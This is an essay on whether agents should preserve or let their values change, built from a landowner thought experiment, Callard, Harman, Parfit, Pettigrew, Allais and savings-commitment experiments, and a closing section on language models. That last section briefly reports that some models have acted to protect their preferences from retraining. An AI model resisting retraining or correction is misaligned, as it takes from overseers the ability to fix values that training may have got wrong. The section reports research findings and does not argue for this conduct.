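The covenant would protect the owner's trees and leave her tastes free to change. Many people go further and hope their tastes will change. In the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, rwallace said that people often alter their preferences in response to experience, argument and social pressure, and even seek out experiences likely to change what they prefer. He admitted that circular preferences can be irrational, but did not say the same of changing preferences.

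The strongest support for this view comes from people's memories of how their values have changed. Suppose somebody had offered to make the owner's preferences permanent when she was fifteen. She cared about horses and popularity then, and thought gardening was for old people. By the four-step argument she had a reason to accept, but at thirty she shudders at the idea. She also has no reason to think she has finished growing up at thirty, and at sixty she may see her present self as she now sees herself at fifteen. The same applies to societies, since a country that had made its values permanent in 1700 might still approve of slavery.

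Nesov can accept all of this, because he never proposed freezing anyone's present wants and he agreed that stopping moral growth would be bad. But he did want to preserve something, and it isn't obvious that anything definite can stay fixed while values grow.

### A dilemma about growth

One critic in the thread argued that there is no worthwhile way to preserve human values while leaving room for new ones. What people value depends on the experiences they are capable of, and the critic thought that the things we value most, such as love and enjoyment, appeared only recently in evolution. Minds with a wider range of experience might value things that nobody can imagine today. Preserving human values as they are would prevent new ones from ever developing. A description general enough to include the new ones would have to be even more general than "avoid pain" and "seek pleasure", and the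 critic thought that preserving anything so vague was a waste of time.

A commenter whom Nesov calls Steven replied that human values could allow some new developments and exclude others. The critic asked what such values would be about, if not the experiences people have now, and what they would preserve. Nesov agreed with Steven. He said that preference need not preserve the satisfaction of our current drives, and that specifying how values may grow is meaningful because "some ways in which values could develop are better than others".

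The owner of the field could write such a specification. She might accept any change that comes from working the land, reading, or arguing with well-informed friends, and reject any that comes from drugs, flattery or the parking company's advertising. This leaves room for her to value something at sixty that she has never heard of today, such as a moss garden, but still excludes a great deal. A constitution with an amendment procedure similarly permits laws that its drafters never imagined and still forbids a coup. Nesov's reply shows that one can preserve a rule for changing a list of ends, whereas the critic's dilemma assumes that one can preserve only the list itself.

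The same difficulty then applies to the rule. At fifteen, the owner would have written a different one, perhaps with no place for books. If she makes her present rule permanent, she can never act on the discovery that grief, say, teaches people things that argument doesn't. If she allows the rule to change, she needs another rule for changing it. Nesov answers that preference, as he defines it, already governs every such level, but nobody can yet extract those instructions from a person.

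A rule about influences also doesn't restrict the values they lead to. Her well-informed friends might eventually persuade her to love car parks. She can accept that result because she trusts the procedure, or she can add limits on the outcome, such as "whatever I come to value, there must be trees". Each limit protects her against one kind of bad change but may also block a good one.

### The believer who signs up for cryonics

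One commenter asked Nesov about a believer in souls who signs up for cryonics, and thought a fixed preference would be bad if it prevented such a conversion. The commenter also suspected that a fixed preference required a fixed ontology, or set of concepts for what the world contains, and pointed out that changing our ontology had served humanity well, at least in helping us control the world. Nesov correctly replied that preference is distinct from belief, but the believer could change in three ways that look the same from outside.

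He might change only his beliefs and keep the same utilities. Suppose he values continuing to exist in some form at 1 and ceasing to exist at 0. Freezing would lower his utility by 0.02, has a 5 per cent chance of working if he has no soul, and adds nothing if he has one. While he is 90 per cent sure he has a soul, the expected benefit of freezing is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is less than 0.02, so he refuses. Once he is only 10 per cent sure, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so he signs up.

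He might instead lose a concept that his preference depended on. If he wanted his soul to be at peace, and there are no souls, then no future satisfies this wish any better than another. To want anything in its place, he has to decide what the wish was about. Cryonics might help if it was about keeping his memories and character, but not if it was about being close to God. To apply Nesov's test for sameness of preference, we ask what he would have wanted done, while he still believed, if there turned out to be no souls. If he would have said "then save my memories", his preference has survived the change. If he had no answer, and reflection wouldn't have given him one, then he has partly made up a new preference when he signs up for cryonics.

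Finally, he might keep believing as firmly as ever that he has a soul, but come to care about something that heaven doesn't offer, such as watching his grandchildren grow up. His values would then have changed in the ordinary sense, but in Nesov's sense his preference would have changed only if he would not have reached the same view on ideal reflection.

A real conversion probably mixes all three, since someone who loses his faith also tends to change his friends, his reading and his attitude to death. This matters for any agent that wants to keep learning without drifting. It can't learn from evidence if it resists every change in how it would act. Resisting only changes in how it describes its goals would let it learn new facts, but it couldn't revise its concepts.

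### Values one cannot yet see

Nesov's reply to the dilemma requires an agent to use its preference to judge possible ways of growing before they happen. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a kind of growth that is hard to judge in advance. Her *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) contrasts two ways of changing oneself, with an example of each from her own life.

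The first is self-cultivation. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, who cooked meat. She already valued hospitality and decided that a good guest should enjoy what her hosts serve, so she set out to acquire a taste for meat. Her commitment to hospitality didn't change, and she knew in advance what she would gain. The second is aspiration. When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could have described her goal only as a fulfilling life, because the fulfilment that classics offered was unlike any she had known. She wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She did these things to find out what was good about them, and their value gradually became clear to her.

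A reflectively consistent agent can cultivate itself freely, because it is only following its existing preference. An aspirant has more trouble justifying her choice, since she gives up things she values for something she barely understands. She could appeal to a general preference for acquiring new preferences, a possibility the philosopher L. A. Paul has raised. Callard objects that this would be as good a reason for emigrating as for having a child. A bare wish to grow therefore doesn't favour any one way of growing over another, which is the fault the critic found in very general values.

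Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has, and concludes that an aspirant could not reach her reasons by rational extrapolation from her current desires. This is a difficulty for Nesov if ideal reflection is an extrapolation of that kind, because the young Callard might have thought for ever about what she already valued without coming to value Greek prose. He could reply that unlimited computing power would let her live through a classics career in imagination. But she could also live through careers in banking or the priesthood, each of which might convert her to its values, so her final values might depend on the order in which she tried them.

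Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that aspirants need a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge, which gave him enough reason to run. As running became easier, he began to notice other pleasures in it, such as sticking to a course despite pain, until he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and he gained more of them as he went on.

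This supports Nesov's view, because it suggests that people can usually find grounds for growth in what they already want. However, the same account also fits drift. The owner of the field might take a job in the city to pay for more trees, buy a car to get to work, come to enjoy driving, and eventually sympathise with drivers who can't find parking. She has good reasons for each step, given her desires at the time, but she ends up wanting to pave the orchard she set out to protect. An agent therefore can't tell growth from drift just by checking that each step was reasonable when it was taken.

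### Being glad afterwards

People often make big decisions by imagining how they will feel about them later. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines when this works. Elizabeth Harman once had to choose between working on that paper and going to the cinema. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a reason to work. Her reasoning was sound because she would be glad about the same thing that made working the better choice.

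Harman compares this with a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love it and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable and won't depend on any mistake, but she should still wait. If she waits, she will love a later child and be glad she had that one instead.

Harman rejects the tempting principle behind such reasoning, which is that you should prefer now what you expect to prefer later, provided the later preference will be reasonable and formed from a position no worse than your present one. She allows that a similar principle may hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom you love, which changes. A woman who became a mother at fourteen can admit that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her actual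 child.

We also can't decide by comparing how glad each choice would make us. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad she did, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does, but that doesn't mean she should have it.

In another of Harman's cases, a woman who likes her own laziness and her habit of challenging authority considers joining the army reserves. She knows the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then approve of the change. Harman thinks this expected approval is not a good reason to enlist. One thing that can defeat such reasoning, she says, is an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

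That point weakens the appeal to memory that defenders of growth begin with. The owner is glad at thirty that nobody fixed her preference at fifteen. But if somebody had, she would still love horses and popularity at thirty, and she would be just as glad of that. Her gladness is evidence that her values have improved only where it rests on a standard that the girl shared. For example, the girl thought gardening was dull without having tried it, and she would have recognised that as a poor basis for a permanent decision. Where the two care about different things, we should expect the woman to be relieved whether or not her values have improved.

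### The young Russian

Philosophers have also considered the opposite case, in which someone acts early to prevent his later self from changing course. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

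Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The middle-aged Russian, however, is thinking clearly and has simply changed his mind. Most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, whatever the promise says. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can therefore hold to her promise only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made it to. Parfit thinks it natural for her to see it this way. She may feel that the young man she loved no longer exists, and that she would betray him by giving in.

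Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning proves too much. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, then the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit's account implies that one self can't commit another. Twenty years would probably have changed the wife too, in which case she never made the promise. And if her husband has in effect died, she is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. Beck adds that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, projects and character traits, so he should keep some of his right to release her.

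Anyone who wants to bind a later self needs to justify doing so. If the later self is the same person, he can normally change his mind, and if he is someone else, it is unclear what entitles the earlier self to decide for him.

Our sympathy for the young Russian may also have little to do with his youth. Suppose he had instead hated the peasants when he was young, signed a document to evict them all, and made his wife promise never to revoke it. In middle age he softens and begs her to revoke it. Few people would want her to refuse, although the case has the same structure as the original. In both versions we seem to side with the self that has the better ideals, whether that is the younger or the older one.

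### Giving every self a vote

If neither the earlier nor the later self has the sole right to decide, they might share that right. Pettigrew proposes something like this in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. While deciding whether to adopt a child, he saw that his current values might favour staying childless, whereas the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. Under his proposal, the agent makes decisions using its current beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of the utilities of its past, present and future selves.

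Suppose the owner knows that by sixty she will want a car park, whatever she does now, and she is deciding whether to sign a covenant that protects the trees:

| Self | Weight | Orchard protected | Field paved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Present | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Future | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.68 | 0.4 |

With these weights, she should sign, but if her future self has more than about 56 per cent of the weight, she should leave the field unprotected. The agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe give all the weight to the present self. In Pettigrew's method, that is one possible weighting among many, so it needs to be justified against the others.

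It is hard to see who could choose the weights. Callard reports the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that such a decision spans two personalities, so any verdict arbitrarily favours one of them. At age thirty, the owner would have to set the weights according to the values she holds then, and at sixty she might set them differently.

Giving an agent's future selves a vote also gives other people a motive to change its values. If the parking company secretly drugs the owner so that she will love car parks, her future self will vote for paving, and the company will profit from its crime. Pettigrew discusses a milder version of this problem in a paper on nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice that steer people towards one option. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but she may approve only because the nudge changed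 her values. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that values can change through outside forces, from within, or with no specific cause, and that hardly anyone has considered what this means for a person's autonomy.

### When revision stops paying

An agent may also want to keep its values open to change because it isn't sure they are right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and rwallace expressed it when he said he might be mistaken in some of his preferences. A small model shows when such doubt makes it worth waiting before settling on a set of values.

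Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her present values are right. She can lock them in now, or leave them open for ten years and lock in whatever values she then has. If her present values are wrong, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten years of experience and argument will correct them. If they are right, there is a 10 per cent chance that she will be talked out of them or drift away from them. Suppose also that only the values she ends up with matter. Her chance of ending up with the right ones is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 if she waits, compared with 0.7 if she locks them in now.

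The result depends on how confident she is at the start:

| Chance that her present values are right | If she fixes them now | If she waits ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

In general, let p be the chance that she is right now, c the chance that waiting corrects a mistake, and d the chance that waiting spoils values that were right. She should wait if

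(1 − p) × c > p × d,

which means that p must be below c/(c + d). With c at 0.6 and d at 0.1, she should stop revising once she is more than about 86 per cent sure.

She could also wait for several decades. If c and d stay the same, her chance of being right rises from 70 per cent to 81, 84.3 and 85.3 over the first three decades, so most of the benefit comes early. But people probably correct their easiest mistakes first. If c falls to 0.2 in the fourth decade, waiting another ten years would reduce her chance from 85.3 to about 80 per cent, so she should fix her values before that decade begins. This assumes that she knows her own p, and overconfident people tend to be the most eager to stop revising their values.

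The model also implies that she should want control that protects her good values without making her mistakes harder to correct. If she could reduce the risk of losing good values from 10 to 2 per cent in this way, waiting would give her an 86.6 per cent chance of being right. A cruder safeguard, such as avoiding everyone who disagrees with her, might halve both the 10 per cent risk and her chance of correcting mistakes. That would leave her with a 75.5 per cent chance of being right, which is worse than having no safeguard.

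All this assumes that values can in some sense be right. If her present wants are the only standard, p is 1 and she has nothing to gain by waiting. If the standard is moral truth, or what she would judge best on ideal reflection, she has a reason to keep her wants open. Her preference, in Nesov's sense, would then stay the same while she found out what it was. The model therefore counts against locking in one's current opinion about what matters but supports protecting one's ability to improve that opinion, which is close to what Nesov wanted.

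### Who judges the change

Some people, like Robin Hanson, seem content for values to change without any such standard. But Hanson was mainly predicting that our descendants' values will differ from ours, and we can't infer from that prediction which changes to welcome. Most parents also don't expect to control their children's tastes and politics, but they would still try to get a child out of a cult.

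They would need some way to distinguish the cult from an education. Drift is change that an agent neither controls nor endorses, so much depends on whose endorsement counts. It could be that of the agent before the change or after it. We might also ask, as Callard does, whether the agent brought about the change by responding to what she took to be reasons, or merely underwent it:

| Change | Approved beforehand? | Approved afterwards? | Made for reasons? |
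|---|---|---|---|
| Callard comes to value classics | Only vaguely | Yes | Yes |
| The company's drug makes the owner love car parks | No | Yes | No |
| The young socialist loses his ideals | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| The man who hated peasants softens | No | Yes | Perhaps |

Asking whether the agent approves of a change afterwards can't separate these cases, because the answer is always yes. Requiring approval beforehand rules out the drug, but it also keeps the second Russian cruel. Asking about the reasons for the change works better, since it rules out the drug and allows classics. But a man who carefully trained himself to be cruel, for what he took to be good reasons, would still pass this test.

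Designers of artificial agents face the same choice of who should judge outcomes. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so that a system can't do well by corrupting the people whose values it serves. Hibbard also wants such systems to adapt as humanity's values evolve. These aims conflict because earlier judges are safer from the system's influence but more likely to have outdated values.

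Nesov would leave the decision to what the agent would conclude on ideal reflection. Joe Carlsmith's doubts in *On the limits of idealized values* apply here too. If different reasonable ways of idealising a person lead to different conclusions, the same change can count as growth under one and drift under another.

Until she has a better test, the owner can at least treat changes in her values according to how easily she could undo the resulting actions. A contractor can pave the field in a week, but an orchard takes many years to grow back. She could therefore let her tastes change freely and commit only to waiting ten years before she fells any trees. This would keep her from acting on a passing enthusiasm while still letting her act on a lasting change of heart.

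## Evidence on whether inconsistent agents seek consistency

The owner's ten-year rule would bind her later self, and economists have offered real people similar deals. They have also shown people conflicts in their own choices and observed how those people responded. None of this tests Nesov's claim directly, because nobody has yet studied an agent that is autonomous in his sense. But his claim treats several wants as one, and we can look for each of them in less autonomous agents. Someone may want their choices to fit together at any one time, may want their preference to stay the same for years, or may want an outside power to enforce it. A person could easily have one of these wants without the others.

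### Correcting inconsistent choices

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was working on the axioms of expected utility. Savage later described them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
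| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 would make him rich for certain and he didn't want to risk getting nothing. But he preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning were nearly the same and the prize was five times as large. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If $2,500,000 has a utility of 1, $0 a utility of 0, and $500,000 a utility of u, then the first preference requires u > 0.1 + 0.89u, which means 0.11u > 0.1, but the second requires 0.11u < 0.1.

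Savage pictured the tickets and saw that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes within each pair. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so he switched to Gamble 3 and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error." An agent that wanted coherent choices would do the same, though Savage had more reason than most people to side with his own theory. Allais thought Savage's original choices were not an error, because only Gamble 1 offers a certain fortune and a reasonable person might value the certainty itself.

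The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried both arguments on other people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They asked 29 subjects to make choices like these, showed each subject an argument for the opposing position, and then asked them to choose again. Few subjects changed their choices, and most still violated Savage's principle.

The gambles were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis. Later experimenters repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 subjects violated Savage's principle and 87 obeyed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. But after reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 switched to violating it, which left 61 violations. The switches toward Savage's principle are therefore weaker evidence that people want to be consistent than they would be on their own.

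The arguments did change the kind of violation. Beforehand, subjects departed from the principle about equally often in both directions. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed the pattern that Allais defended, and the other 11 followed the reverse pattern, which has no well-known defence. So people may be willing to correct only the inconsistencies they can't justify.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted to follow, so that any later conflict would be between two of a person's own decisions rather than between the person and an expert. Their main results come from 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

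Each rule appeared as a diagram of coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery with prizes of up to $30. The transitivity diagram meant that if a subject chose black over grey and grey over white, the experimenters would choose black over white for her. She could accept the rule or make that last choice herself, and her decision could determine what she earned. She then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier subjects had often broken the rules on similar ones. Finally, she saw each rule she had accepted next to any of her choices that broke it. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both, or leave everything alone.

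About 85 per cent of subjects accepted each of six standard rules, including 83 per cent for transitivity. To check that people weren't agreeing to whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, which only about 11 per cent accepted.

Accepting a rule did not make people better at following it. Subjects broke rules they had accepted 30 per cent of the time and rules they had declined 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. What they did when they saw the conflict depended a lot on the rule:

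| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed their choices in some other way. Savage's first answers to Allais violated independence, the axiom about mixing a third possibility into two options.

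People usually revise their preferences when they notice that they are circular, which is fairly good evidence that many people want their choices to be coherent in at least this respect. The evidence that people want to satisfy the independence axiom is weaker, and it is hard to tell why. Subjects may have agreed with Allais in rejecting the axiom, or they may not have understood how a rule about mixtures applied to the lotteries they were given.

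Some of those who left a conflict alone were probably just tired. Subjects left conflicts alone 31 per cent of the time at their first opportunity to revise choices under a given rule and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, which led more of them to accept the rules and gave them more conflicts to deal with. In that version, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. This fits the proviso about cost in the four-step argument, since a minute's thought may not be worth it to a subject whose inconsistency might lose her a few dollars.

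Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using the independence rule and its opposite. Again, far more people accepted independence (75 per cent) than its opposite (25 per cent). But when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases for both rules. Some may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. In the laboratory, by contrast, subjects who removed a conflict did so by changing their choices 79 per cent of the time for the standard rules, but only 36 per cent for the opposite rules.

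The online subjects also answered ten puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36 per cent against 17), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27 per cent against 30). People who dropped independence took longer to make their first click than people who changed their choices (41 seconds against 28).

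This counts slightly against the view that reflection leads to consistency, since the more reflective subjects were no more favorable to the axiom once they saw what it required. But being good at puzzles is very different from the ideal reflection Nesov had in mind, and 41 seconds is little time to reconsider one's theory of choice.

Neither experiment let subjects say that they couldn't rank two lotteries, so neither can show whether people want to fill gaps in their preferences. The experiments also can't show whether people want to keep their preferences from drifting over time, because all the conflicting choices came from a single session of about an hour. Someone may be happy to correct conflicting choices made within an hour and still not mind having quite different preferences in twenty years.

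Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. An agent that could lose a lot by being incoherent has more reason to examine its choices. But the appeal of a certain payoff, which misled Savage, is stronger when the payoff is a fortune than when it is $6. We therefore can't simply extrapolate from students in a laboratory to an agent whose choices affect the whole world.

### Binding a later self

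People who choose to restrict their own future choices show some desire for their present plans to prevail over their later wishes. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial of a savings account with such a restriction at the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened one couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so it added only the restriction.

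Of the 710 people, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened the account. Most of them (140) chose a date, and the rest chose an amount. Nearly half were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday, and a fifth for education. Most also paid a small fee for a box to collect coins at home, which only the bank could unlock.

The survey had asked people to choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Some became more patient when both payments were further away. Such a person might choose 200 pesos today over 250 in a month, but prefer 250 pesos in seven months to 200 in six. If she means both answers, she can predict that she will change her mind as the payments come closer. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account. Among men the tendency was similar but could have been due to chance.

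After a year, savings had risen by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in the comparison group, a gain of 81 percentage points relative to their savings before the trial. This average includes people who turned the account down. Only about half of the clients who opened an account had deposited money in it after twelve months, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation.

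These clients wanted an enforcer, though a very modest one. The bank would refuse to release their money early except after a death in the family, in a medical emergency, or if they moved away. They had agreed to a rule with conditions, as Nesov thought rwallace could do with his genie. Nobody asked the bank to apply the exceptions in the first six months. But a client whose goal was a chosen amount could have briefly borrowed the rest from a friend and emptied the account, and the locked box was easy to break. The clients could also get their money back eventually, whereas nobody can withdraw from an arrangement with a singleton.

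The trial is weaker evidence that people want their preferences to stay unchanged. A client who locks up her Christmas money in June can still want to spend it in September. She only makes sure that the want has no effect, as the owner of the field would with a covenant. She also probably regards the September urge as a lapse and expects to be glad of the restriction by December. That makes her more like Parfit's smoker than his Russian, who feared that his ideals would change permanently. To test whether people want unchanging preferences, the bank would have had to offer an account that stopped them from ever deciding that education mattered more to them than parties. It seems unlikely that 28 per cent of them would have opened one.

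The 508 people who declined did not necessarily lack a desire for consistency, either. They may have had no trouble saving, needed access to the money, or disliked the account.

Later work makes even the acceptances harder to interpret. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. The experiment offered contracts that restricted people's options or imposed penalties, with no chance of financial gain. As in the Philippines, many people accepted, and they exercised more as a result.

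But people who were more time-inconsistent, or believed they were, were hardly more likely to accept the contracts. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. If people had signed mainly to restrain their later selves, we would expect this information to increase demand. Some may have signed because they felt optimistic, or because going to the gym sounded like the right thing to want. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts made people worse off overall, and that paying people to exercise would have achieved the same change more efficiently.

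Even people who want to bind themselves may be bad at it. *When Commitment Fails* describes another trial in the Philippines, in which clients agreed to save in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. The offer raised savings considerably, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted. The most likely explanation is that they set their penalties too low.

Suppose a client expects that when an instalment falls due, spending the money instead will be worth 100 pesos to her, so she sets a penalty of 150. If spending it turns out to be worth 300, she spends the money and pays the penalty. She has failed to save and is 150 pesos poorer than if she had never signed. A penalty of 350 would have worked, but she chose 150 because she underestimated how tempted she would be.

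Clients whose answers suggested that they understood their self-control problems were less likely to take up the instalment product and less likely to default. They may have realised that a weak penalty wouldn't keep them saving. People in general also seem to have found the instalment product less attractive than one that simply restricted withdrawals. Innovations for Poverty Action reports take-up rates of 27 per cent and 42 per cent, respectively.

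An agent could likewise accept the four-step argument and still misjudge the downsides it has to compare. The clients who defaulted lost a modest sum and could learn from it, but an agent that built a faulty singleton because it underestimated its own drift would probably not get a second attempt.

Testing Nesov's claim on individual humans introduces two opposing biases. People lose less by drifting than an autonomous agent would, so they have less reason to stop it. But many people also have cravings and moods they disown, which a machine might lack. If most human self-binding is a defence against temptation, such a machine might have less use for it. We can't say which bias is larger, so the take-up rate for savings accounts, whether high or low, is weak evidence about the kind of agent Nesov described.

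### Changing one's own character

Whether people would take a drug to improve their personality is a better test of whether they want to stay as they are. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance various abilities. Subjects were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory.

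Like Gandhi, these subjects seem to have guarded their traits even from changes that other people might call improvements. But the traits were not preferences in Nesov's sense. A shy woman can want to be more at ease at parties, and a drug that relaxed her would then help her get what she already wants.

Riis and colleagues also varied the advertising. When the slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves, rather than as making them better than they were, subjects became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred the drugs for less fundamental ones. They appear to have objected to becoming somebody else rather than to change as such, and the slogan was enough to persuade some of them that they wouldn't. Nesov could welcome this result, because people who are willing to change their present traits to become more truly themselves are treating something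 deeper as fixed. But if a slogan can change their minds, a skilful advertiser could also persuade them to accept drift.

Refusing a pill is easier than preventing drift, which happens unless an agent acts to stop it. People also often stick with what they have when someone proposes a change. A closer test would offer people a pill that kept their character unchanged for the next thirty years. The reluctance that Riis and colleagues found might lead people to refuse this pill too, since it would also interfere with who they are.

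### Language models

Researchers can question a language model far more often than any person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and tested how well a single utility function could account for each model's answers. The fit was better for larger and more capable models, and their choices contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

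This finding about coherent choices suggests that capable systems may end up with fairly coherent preferences, but not that incoherent systems try to acquire them. Omohundro's argument was about agents that examine themselves and repair what they find. The models in this study did not repair themselves, and their coherence increased along with many other abilities as their developers trained them.

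The method also has limits. If a model must always pick one of two outcomes, a gap in its preferences will look like a weak preference or a tie. Its answers may also depend on how someone asks the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural values changed with small differences in survey format. An agent whose answer changes with the layout of a question may not have a settled preference to protect.

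*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether models would keep to a goal in a simulated stock-trading task when pressured to pursue other goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some added support, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, apparently partly because they continued patterns in the growing record of what had already happened.

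This experiment measures a simple form of the ability that Nesov calls reflective consistency, but it doesn't show whether the models wanted to preserve anything. A model that drifts into a new goal by copying its recent behaviour hasn't considered consistency and rejected it. The original goal also came from the experimenters' instructions, so a model that drops it may have lost track of a task without any change in its preferences, as an employee might forget a manager's request.

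In other experiments, some models have acted to protect their existing preferences from retraining, but this behaviour varies widely between models and situations.

Developers also try to influence what a model will want for itself. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a constitution describing the character and values it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic wants Claude to examine these values and endorse them on reflection. But it asks Claude not to undermine people's efforts to correct or retrain it, because training is imperfect and may have given Claude bad values that nobody has noticed.

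Here a developer has a practical reason to build something like an agent that declines the power to fix its own preference, although such an agent may have seemed an artificial counterexample to Nesov's claim. If the training worked, Claude would be content with its values and still let people change them. It might agree that a change would be a loss by its present standards, but give more weight to the risk that those standards are wrong. It is unclear whether training can produce this attitude, or whether the attitude would survive in a much more capable system.

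Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's endorsement of the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, since Anthropic trained Claude on it. The same problem arises when using any language model to learn whether agents want consistency. Its training text probably includes Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments that machines will protect their goals, and many stories in which they do. A model that defends its values may have reasoned its way to doing so, or it may be repeating what people have written about machines like it.
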